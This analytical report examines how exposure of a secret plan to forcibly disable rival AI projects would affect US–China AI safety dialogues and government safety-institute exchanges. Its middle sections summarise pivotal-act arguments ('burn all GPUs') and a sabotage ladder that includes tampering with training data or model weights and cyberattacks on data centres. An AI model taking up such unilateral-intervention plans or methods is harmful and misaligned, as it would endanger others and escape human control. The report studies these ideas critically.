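# How exposure of a secret plan for unilateral AI intervention would affect AI safety dialogues and safety-institute exchanges

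## The dialogues and institute exchanges at issue

AI safety dialogues are meetings at which scientists, scholars and former officials from different countries, sometimes joined by serving officials, discuss how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and what might prevent it. The dialogues most relevant to this report include both Chinese and American participants. Separately, a group of mostly allied governments compare methods through their safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. An American and a Chinese research centre began a series of dialogues in 2019, and the scientists' meetings known as IDAIS began in 2023. The first official US–China talks on AI and the institutes' network both date from 2024.

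A unilateral AI plan is a plan to use powerful AI to stop, disable or dominate other parties' AI projects without their consent. If a company or state linked to these contacts were found to have such a plan, the other side might conclude that the talk of safety had been a cover, or the meetings might go on because each side still had its own reasons to attend. There is no known case of such an exposure, so any account of its effects has to reason from how the channels work and from older cases in other fields.

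### Official, unofficial and mixed talks

Diplomats classify contacts of this kind by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments. Representatives speak under instruction, and their agreements can commit the state. Track II talks are unofficial talks among scientists, scholars and former officials, usually run by a think tank or a university and often known to the governments concerned. Participants speak for themselves, so they can raise ideas that would seem like offers if they came from an official, and their agreements bind no one. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and unofficial experts.

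KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, published shortly before the two presidents met in September 2026, describes the aim of Track II as building understanding and working towards recommendations that both sides can accept. Governments also use it as a back channel. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, took part in several such discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She said people spoke more candidly there, partly because they didn't have to reach a consensus that would become public. Scott Kennedy works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank whose economic dialogue with Chinese counterparts includes AI. He sees a more practical benefit in each side learning the other's red lines, how it makes decisions and how it might react in different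 scenarios.

A meeting in Beijing on 12 November 2026 illustrates Track 1.5, though it concerned US–China relations in general. News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, local governments, think tanks and universities on one side, and representatives of American political parties and of the strategic and business community on the other. The outlet does not use the term Track 1.5, but the mix of participants fits it. In such meetings, officials hear directly from outside experts and the outsiders learn what officials will consider, but an observer may find it hard to tell who speaks for a state.

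Military contacts between the United States and China show most clearly how a Track II meeting can feed into official talks. China broke off direct military-to-military discussions after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran was then the top China official on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign policy. She told KPBS that the American side used Track II dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics, and that officials then negotiated through formal channels. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military dialogue at their summit in Woodside, California, in 2023. Military contacts were still taking place three years later. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports three days of maritime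 safety talks in Shanghai that ended on 20 November 2026.

Beran's account comes from one participant on one side, but it is specific, and it is evidence against the view that scientists and scholars in Track II act apart from their states. In this case, a government raised its own ideas at an unofficial meeting, listened to the response and took the result home. This closeness between government and participants made the channel useful, but a suspicious reader would point to it if a participant's government turned out to have been planning something else.

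In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, says that only years of quiet Track II discussion made this agreement possible. It is easy to accept that the discussion came first, but much harder to show that the agreement depended on it, since both governments had their own reasons to want it. Kennedy claims less for unofficial talks. He says they can buy time and prepare the ground but need some government support on both sides, and that where political leadership is missing, "Track Twos don't fill that vacuum."

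### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known unofficial series on the dangers of advanced AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

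Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs the series. The Forum began as a project inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and became independent in the second half of 2024. Its local partners are the Berggruen Institute in Venice and, in Shanghai, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The Forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs.

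IDAIS held four meetings between October 2023 and July 2025, and each produced a statement in English and Chinese.

| Meeting | Date | What the statement called for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | 31 October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines against AI that replicates or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its creators, helps to build weapons of mass destruction or conducts cyberattacks |
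| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Treatment of AI safety as a global public good; emergency preparedness agreements; safety assurance frameworks; more money for safety research and for ways of verifying safety claims |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safety assurance from developers before and after release; verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards; systems built to be safe from the start |

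The format has changed little since Beijing. Participants first discuss technical and governance questions and settle the text of a statement, then take it to people with power. In Beijing they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic. In Venice a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, the former President of Ireland, joined on the second day. In Shanghai the scientists met senior Chinese officials and technology executives after their own discussions. The core sessions of IDAIS are therefore Track II, and the later sessions with policymakers are closer to Track 1.5.

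The mix of signatories further blurs the line between unofficial dialogues and official exchanges. Alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, the signatories include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed in Beijing and Venice, and an executive of Singapore's media and communications regulator signed in Venice. A few signatories worked for Chinese and American AI developers. One person can thus connect an unofficial dialogue with a government testing body or a company that builds advanced models, and would bring news about that body or company into the dialogue.

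The published record consists of the statements, the names of the signatories and short accounts of what the group discussed. In Venice, for instance, the sessions covered early-warning thresholds, safety institutes, verification and international governance. These summaries show what the group endorsed, but they would be of little help to an outsider trying to establish, two years later, what a particular participant had asked or been told in informal conversation. The statements do set a standard, though. On a plain reading, the Beijing text rules out AI that seeks power or conducts cyberattacks, which is much of what an attempt to disable a rival's AI by force would require. A signatory who had known of such a plan would have signed a text that condemned its likely tools.

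### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its neighbours

A narrower and older channel is the Track II dialogue on AI and international security that the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives its history. The two institutions had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, spanning three US presidential terms, the pandemic and the break in military contacts. Each side has issued interim research reports, and the project has produced three reports on AI terminology.

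Because the subject is military, terminology is a more substantial result of seven years of dialogue than it may sound. Two governments that agree to keep an AI system "under human control" have agreed on very little if one means that a person approves each action and the other means that a person can switch the system off. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, lists terminology among the subjects of the two countries' Track II talks on AI. The others are loss of control over AI systems, cyber threats, the use of AI in biology, and confidence-building measures (small steps rivals take to reassure each other about their intentions).

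Her colleague Sun Chenghao says that in the next stage, experts could break nuclear weapons systems and conflict scenarios down into steps of deployment and decision, and look for the risk that AI brings to each step. They could also discuss whether the principle of human control should extend from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, a question of definition and scope that he would start in Track II. He sees little prospect of mutual transparency soon because nuclear capabilities are so sensitive, and he would rather have governments build on principles they already share than rush into technical military cooperation. He says think tanks, scholars and retired military officers can keep the conversation going in the meantime.

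Tsinghua co-hosts the dialogue, so its scholars' view that the meetings keep deepening mutual understanding should be discounted like any organiser's account of its own event. Their tally of meetings and reports is more reliable because Brookings could contradict it, but it shows only that the dialogue has lasted. IDAIS gathers a large and changing group of eminent scientists around a public text, while the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has two fixed institutional hosts and a long run of meetings, so damage to the two series may take different forms.

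Other American bodies run dialogues that touch on AI. The National Committee on US–China Relations, which Beran was about to lead when she spoke to KPBS, has worked on exchanges between the two countries since 1972. It runs several Track II discussions and planned to take up AI again in the months after the September summit. For such talks to work, Beran said, both sides need to be confident that the talks offer a "safe space".

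That confidence was already low, so news of a secret hostile plan would reach two governments already inclined to suspect one. In the weeks before the summit, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and threatened sanctions. Beijing accused Washington of using chip export controls to hold back Chinese AI. A call by American AI companies for a worldwide slowdown in the most advanced development was poorly received in China. Some Track II participants also found the Trump administration less engaged with their work than its predecessors had been. Sacks and Shanahan nevertheless describe a growing sense of shared danger among the Chinese experts they meet. Xiao, writing from the Chinese side, sees the same concern but worries that each government will increasingly interpret the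 other's technical failures as hostile acts.

### The safety institutes' network

The safety institutes and equivalent offices of governments that are mostly on good terms have a separate network. They launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so the Network's joint work on testing models reaches Chinese experts only through what members publish or share elsewhere.

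### The official US–China talks

For most of the period since 2019, there was little official dialogue alongside the unofficial ones. US and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Xiao and colleagues recount that they talked about the technology's risks and how the world might govern it. Biden and Xi reached their nuclear understanding that November. After Donald Trump returned to office, he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, and both sides said they would continue to pursue cooperation on AI. The next institutional step came in May 2026, when the two presidents met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Tsinghua authors call this a resumption, acknowledging that the Geneva track had lapsed.

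The new dialogue opened in New York on 20 September 2026, alongside trade negotiations. Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026) names Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the leader of the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the leaders of the American side. China's Commerce Ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier AI talks in Geneva had taken place outside that mechanism. Because the same officials also negotiate tariffs, a dispute over chips or minerals could hold up the safety talks even if nobody involved had any complaint about them.

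Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that China and the United States agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, a further round in November and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

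Most of what is public about the channel's purpose comes from Bessent. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that in September he spoke of an emergency hotline and a common understanding of the main risks, among them runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace. A private company might count as a non-state actor. He did not list deliberate action by one government against the other's AI, so it is unclear whether the channel would help if one government were alarmed about the other.

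On 10 November he told the National Committee on US–China Relations, which also hosts unofficial talks, that the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the governments also expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. If they do, the official US–China track will include a kind of exchange that the Network reserves for its members. A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

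Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China promised greater cooperation on AI in its readout, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day Trump told reporters he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

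Bessent went further the same day, saying that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that relies on AI. Such an agreement would be considerably broader than the 2024 nuclear understanding. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it and that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, a gap that TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also stresses. Xi's published remark about human control is consistent with such an agreement but does not confirm it, so for now the claim rests on Bessent's statement alone.

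UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, says both governments had by then confirmed November 27 for the promised round and that their teams were working out the agenda, participants and topics, again within the trade mechanism. It remains unclear whether the officials met that day and, if so, with what result.

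## Plans for unilateral AI intervention and the dispute over keeping them secret

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, opposes plans for a company to forcibly stop others from building dangerous AI. His *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) describes four ways an organisation with AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) might try to shut down every other AGI project in the world. Through cyber sabotage, it could hack into competitors' systems and destroy their data. Through physical sabotage, it could use tiny robots to find and wreck the hardware that AI depends on, without directly harming anyone. Through social sabotage, it could use AI to generate mass media campaigns that get competitors closed down by legal means. Through threats, it could demonstrate one of these powers and then tell competitors to shut down "or else".

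Critch counts all four methods as force, even if nobody is hurt, because each violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. This definition is wide enough to cover plans that would look very different if leaked. Instructions for wiping a rival's servers would be hard to explain away, but a draft media campaign against a careless competitor could pass for ordinary lobbying, and its writers might never have thought of it as an attack.

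### The pivotal act

AI safety writers call a plan of this kind a "pivotal act". The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the earliest organisations to study the dangers of advanced AI. It originally covered any action, forcible or not, that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* includes one person's recollection that the first discussions took place in about 2020 and that the term came into wider use when MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021. Most people probably learned the meaning from context rather than from the definition. The examples they argue about tend to involve force, but someone who wrote "pivotal act" in a memo could have meant a peaceful action.

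In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues for a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. Building a weak, harmless system wouldn't help either, because someone else would later build a strong one. He concludes that actors with AGI must use it to carry out a pivotal act while only one or a few of them have it.

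His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train and run AI. He says he wouldn't want to do this, because the nanomachines sent to find the chips would have to work in an extremely complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align with its makers' intentions. Every pivotal act he knows of is outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can propose in public without scandal, so he chose one that he can truthfully say he doesn't advocate if anyone is outraged. He uses it only to indicate how much power a pivotal act would take. He also argues that no mild action would be enough, because anything capable of stopping all other AGI projects is too powerful to be safe by default.

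Yudkowsky tells his readers that he is using a stand-in for acts he expects to remain unacceptable in public. The passage shows that a person can argue for a pivotal act in general without saying which one they have in mind. It is not evidence that Yudkowsky or anyone else has a plan, and someone with a secret plan would be unlikely to publish the argument for it.

### Critch's case against the intention

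Critch heard a shorter version of this argument from dozens of people. Its premises are that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the first group to build AGI safely lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. Its conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the danger and agrees that other projects would probably go wrong if the world let them run. He rejects the conclusion because a developer doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute. Before it has AGI, it will probably have built other systems with surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

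His more important claim for the dialogues is that the intention does damage long before anyone acts on it. A company with such a plan has to hire people who will accept or tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. These employees find it hard to cooperate in good faith with neighbouring institutions, which lose interest in working with them. As the team grows, its members begin to suspect one another of abandoning the plan. If they get a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

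Competitors who hear of the plan race harder and take more risks, because they now expect whoever builds AGI first to decide the future for everyone. They may also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware can go wrong and injure people. Critch expects word to get out "via staff turnover and other channels". In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear the company's own staff. Someone willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might leave with a thumb drive and try to use an AGI against their employer.

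These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of a company that held such a plan and suffered for it. The mechanisms are plausible, because people change jobs and a firm that expects an attack prepares for one. But a plan can cause fear and racing only if somebody outside the company knows about it or suspects it. If a handful of people kept a plan perfectly secret, it might damage their own dealings with outsiders, but much of the harm that Critch describes would occur all at once, when the plan was exposed.

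Critch would like humanity to develop ways of shutting down AI by destroying hardware quickly, such as non-nuclear devices that emit electromagnetic pulses. These could be used against an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or a country that is developing AGI unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build them. An outside body with a known mandate could hold the same equipment without giving every developer a reason to fear its competitors.

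Critch's second post illustrates the distinction with an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with a distributed network of pulse emitters that disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in various jurisdictions. Critch considers the process safer because it happens piecemeal and doesn't keep alarming people with the prospect of one group changing the whole world by itself. He admits that it would involve very hard coordination problems and doesn't predict that humanity will solve them. A pivotal process would need agreements between rival states, which Track II dialogues try to prepare, while a developer that could carry out a pivotal act wouldn't need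 such agreements.

### Would anyone else act in time?

Some readers objected that Critch was assigning the job to institutions that would not do it. One commenter on his first post wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world much like the present one, in which they worry about extinction from AGI and most organisations don't. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help, the commenter argued, if they have no way to make the United Nations care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote. The commenter agreed with Critch about the drawbacks of advocating aggressive unilateral action, but disagreed about whether evidence of danger would persuade global institutions to act. Successful dialogues between rival states would support Critch's view.

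Another objection is that delay is itself dangerous. A commenter on the second post expected cautious developers to be much slower than their rivals already, so each extra partner or procedure makes them more likely to finish too late or cut corners on safety to catch up. A developer that does nothing is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but one may still follow. The commenter compared this with the early COVID-19 pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration blocked testing. This prevented any harm the tests might have caused, but the commenter thought the lack of testing did much more harm. The argument holds only if AGI is likely to destroy the world within a few years of its invention, as the commenter believed. With more time, delay would do less harm and there would be more chance to find out whether governments can agree.

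Yudkowsky also replied to Critch's second post, asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, and he thought Critch's alternative sounded milder only because it was vague. Another commenter, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, asked what the immune system would do if it were in the United States and the suspected rogue AI were in China or Russia. If it fired a pulse weapon across the border, the other country might see little difference between that and a missile attack.

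Critch had set aside whether the immune system he described would work, so these objections don't refute his general preference for many actors over one. But they do show that having many actors is not enough, because a group of allied states and companies could divide the work among themselves and still act unilaterally towards a country outside the group. China, which is not a member of the Network, could reasonably see a shutdown system built by the Network's members as a plan against it.

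### How a taboo could hide plans

Critch's critics also feared that his argument would make people conceal their views. A commenter on the second post warned against a norm that treats a large share of possible strategies as villainous and closed to discussion. Many people think a pivotal act may be necessary, the commenter wrote, but most are probably unwilling to say so because they expect a hostile reaction. The commenter added that informed people already disguise their views on AGI, always by making the future sound more normal than they expect. The commenter wanted scholars to discuss pivotal acts openly, work through scenarios and put probabilities on them, even if the best idea sounded terrible as a soundbite.

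Critch wanted people to speak more plainly, not to stay silent. He had often met people who said things like some company "should just melt all the chip fabs" once it had AGI. When pressed, some explained that they were exaggerating, but at least a dozen others with similar views were serious. Critch wanted fewer ambiguous jokes because a listener who missed the exaggeration might be badly frightened. An investigator reading a company's leaked messages years later would also have difficulty telling exaggeration from serious intent, and might not be able to ask the writer.

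A taboo on unilateral AI plans could either increase or reduce the number of hidden ones, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 10 per cent of developers have such a plan and 20 per cent of those hide it, so that 2 per cent of all developers have a hidden plan. If a taboo persuades half of the planners to give up but 90 per cent of the rest hide their plans, the share of developers with a hidden plan rises to 4.5 per cent. More than twice as many plans could then come out as a surprise, even though fewer exist. If only 30 per cent of the remaining planners hide their plans, the share falls to 1.5 per cent.

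Nobody knows how many AI companies have secret plans for unilateral intervention, and a company's silence is weaker evidence that it has no plan if admitting to one would ruin it. Critch wrote in 2022 that successful developers such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to espouse pivotal acts. This was his impression from talking to people in the field, and a company hiding a plan would have tried to give the same impression. A participant in the dialogues who privately thinks forcible intervention may be necessary has good reason not to say so in front of foreign colleagues. If the view later comes out, the silence may look like deception even if there was never a plan.

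### When states threaten sabotage

Governments could also try to stop rival AI projects, and one prominent proposal depends on their openly saying they would. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the AI data company Scale AI at the time. MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack first. Under MAIM, a state that bids aggressively for dominance through AI has to expect rivals to sabotage its project. Rivals have reason to do so because a state in sole control of a superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) could dominate them, and a state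 that lost control of one would endanger everybody.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the sabotage as a ladder that begins with espionage, which a state uses to identify targets. The next step is covert sabotage. Insiders, some of them under extortion, tamper with training data or with a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), while hackers quietly disrupt the training so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply come next, then physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The cyber and physical sabotage that Critch imagines would achieve much the same result, but his attacker needs AGI first, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think that governments can already do most of what they describe.

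The lowest rung, spying, is the most relevant to the dialogues. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could identify developers' projects or collect information on their scientists' professional activities. They mention using an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, to spy on a company. But an international meeting would also be an obvious place to learn what a scientist is working on, so a state that took the advice seriously would have a reason to care about who attends.

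They deny that they advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They compare themselves to Cold War analysts who described nuclear deterrence without wanting nuclear war, and they contrast MAIM with the pivotal act, in which a company or other non-state actor might use advanced AI to do something like melt all GPUs. The denial is fair with respect to carrying out attacks, but they do recommend that states expand their stock of cyberattacks for use against AI projects. A government that did so would have detailed plans for disabling a rival's AI, and someone could leak them.

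But a threat deters only those who know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the steps of escalation clear and argue that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. They also propose inspections and joint off-switches, which would require negotiation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how long such an arrangement could last. Better monitoring may make covert sabotage less and less feasible, and if projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A government in that position would have a strong motive to look for new methods of sabotage and keep them secret, since a rival that knew of them could defend against them.

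### Secret plans and declared leads

A state can also declare that it means to stay ahead in AI. Rivals may dislike such a strategy as much as a secret plan, but they can respond to it from the start. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, publicly recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to build advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the aim as a strategic monopoly and argue that China would not wait for the program to succeed. They say satellites could easily observe the facility, an attack could destroy it, and a large share of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

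Chinese scientists could read about the recommendation and raise it at the next meeting, and their American colleagues could defend it or distance themselves from it. They already work this way with American export controls on chips. Beijing resents those controls, but they are public. Chinese scientists have no chance to raise a secret plan before it comes out, and when it does, people have to reconsider conversations they held without knowing about it.

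Making a strategy public doesn't change what it would do to others. A government that announced it would use superintelligence to disable every foreign AI project would still have a unilateral AI plan, and its rivals might well leave the talks over it. Public strategies can also have secret parts. A state might openly aim for a lead in AI while one of its agencies secretly prepared to corrupt a rival's training runs. The further those preparations went beyond the public policy, the more damage their exposure would do.

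### Four degrees of involvement

The effect on a dialogue should also depend on how involved the dialogue was in the plan. The four degrees of involvement below are original to this report, and the examples are invented.

| Degree of involvement | Invented example |
|---|---|
| No link | A frontier developer planned to disable its rivals' data centres. Nobody at the dialogue worked for the company, advised it or took its money. |
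| A participant's employer held the plan | A safety researcher from the company attended three meetings. A closed team in another building had written the plan and never told her about it. |
| A participant knew of the plan | A retired official who advised the company read the plan before he flew to a meeting. He discussed red lines against cyberattacks there, kept quiet about the plan and reported nothing back. |
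| Someone used the dialogue for the plan | The planners asked a participant to find out how a foreign laboratory backs up its models. He brought it up at dinner as a question about accident recovery and sent them the answer. |

A dialogue is rated by the degree of involvement of its most closely involved participant, so one person can move the whole group from the top of the table to the bottom. Officials start further down than independent scholars because, if a state held the plan, its Track I negotiators and safety-institute staff would all work for the planner, even if none of them had heard of the plan.

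The degrees also require different evidence. Employment and funding records can usually show whether a participant worked for the company. To establish that somebody knew of the plan, an investigator would need messages, meeting notes or a witness. To prove that someone used the dialogue, the investigator would also have to connect the planners' request with a question at the meeting and a report afterwards. The question alone would prove little, because a scientist who knew of no plan might ask how a laboratory backs up its models out of concern about accidents.

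## The view that exposure would discredit the dialogues

A scientist at an international meeting can't check why a foreign colleague asks a question, so she relies on what she already believes about him, his employer and his government. If she later learned that his employer had been planning to disable foreign AI projects, she would have reason to reconsider their conversations, and some would look different. On this view, the news would discredit past meetings as well as future ones.

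Suppose that in 2025 an American researcher asked a Chinese colleague how her laboratory would notice if someone tampered with its training data. This was a sensible safety question, because tampered data can make a model behave dangerously, but tampering is also one of the methods of covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. After the exposure she would wonder whether he had asked on the planners' behalf. She couldn't tell from memory, since an honest researcher and a spy might have used the same words.

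Exposure would also change how people see calls for restraint. The red lines that IDAIS participants drew up in Beijing rule out AI that improves itself autonomously. A group that hoped to reach powerful AI first and then shut down everyone else would benefit if its rivals respected that line and it did not. If an American signatory turned out to have ties to a unilateral AI plan, critics in China could accuse the Chinese signatories of helping a competitor, even if those signatories had been sincere. Officials might then be slower to listen to them in future.

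Later meetings would be less useful because their value lies in candour, as Samm Sacks said of her own talks in Shanghai and Beijing. Scientists who feared that their answers might be used to plan an attack would stick to published work or clear their remarks with their employers. The meetings might continue and even produce joint statements, but participants would learn little from them.

Distrust can also spread to people who had nothing to do with the deception. In Pakistan, vaccination rates fell after people learned that the CIA had used a vaccination drive as cover. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, cites a count of 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. If a leak revealed that planners had used one of the 12, but not which one, participants in the other 11 would have trouble showing that theirs was not involved.

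A government might also break off talks to show its anger, without deciding that they had been a sham. After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, as Kimmel recalls, China suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement as well as military matters. It had earlier pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet. China suspended the climate talks even though they had nothing to do with Taiwan. A plan to sabotage AI would bear directly on a dialogue about AI safety, so a milder response would be surprising. But a government can end a suspension once it has made its point, as China did with the military talks, while lost trust in particular people may take longer to return.

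### Chinese readings of American safety proposals

An exposed plan would reach an audience in China that has often read that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold the country back. The clearest recent case began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American frontier developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China and that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

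The state-run newspaper Global Times responded the next day with an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports the editorial's claim that the essay's true aim was to curb Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and shut China out of global governance. UDN's *美國巨頭以安全為由 陸官媒：AI新倡議是新冷戰劇本* (2026) quotes more of the Chinese text, in which the newspaper accuses Amodei of wanting to choke China first and negotiate a joint slowdown only once the gap had widened.

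ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists three measures that the editorial named as part of this agenda: the ban on chips and chipmaking machinery, action against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights. Many safety researchers would want developers to guard their weights even if China had no AI industry, because a criminal group could also steal them. But a reader who already thinks the goal is containment will see this precaution as another barrier.

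Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Chen Yixin, a top security official, accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. China Daily, another state newspaper, called the companies' appeal a coordinated attempt to slow China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

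The critics were partly right, since Amodei openly asked for measures to keep China behind. But they also claimed that safety was a pretext for containment, and their only evidence was their own reading of a published essay. Documents showing that an American developer had talked about safety in public while secretly planning to disable Chinese AI would give them much better evidence.

The suspicion did not begin with Amodei. In November 2024, Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu wrote in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* that American "suppression" of Chinese technology greatly reduced China's willingness to cooperate on AI, and that talks held alongside it were unlikely to build trust. A few months later, Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) applied an older complaint about American policy to AI. In East View Press' *AI for good major countries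 should shoulder their responsibility*, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, similarly argues that some Americans play up a threat from Chinese AI because outright blocks on scientific and commercial exchange are hard to justify.

In July 2026 Hu Dingkun of the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily extended the charge to how American companies release their models. In *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, Hu objected that the US government had temporarily barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models, and that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government. He argued that "safety" was a pretext for keeping the best tools in American hands. He also cited a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had worked with Anthropic to use its Mythos model for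 cyberattacks. A reader who believed this secondhand report could easily imagine a safety-minded developer with an offensive plan.

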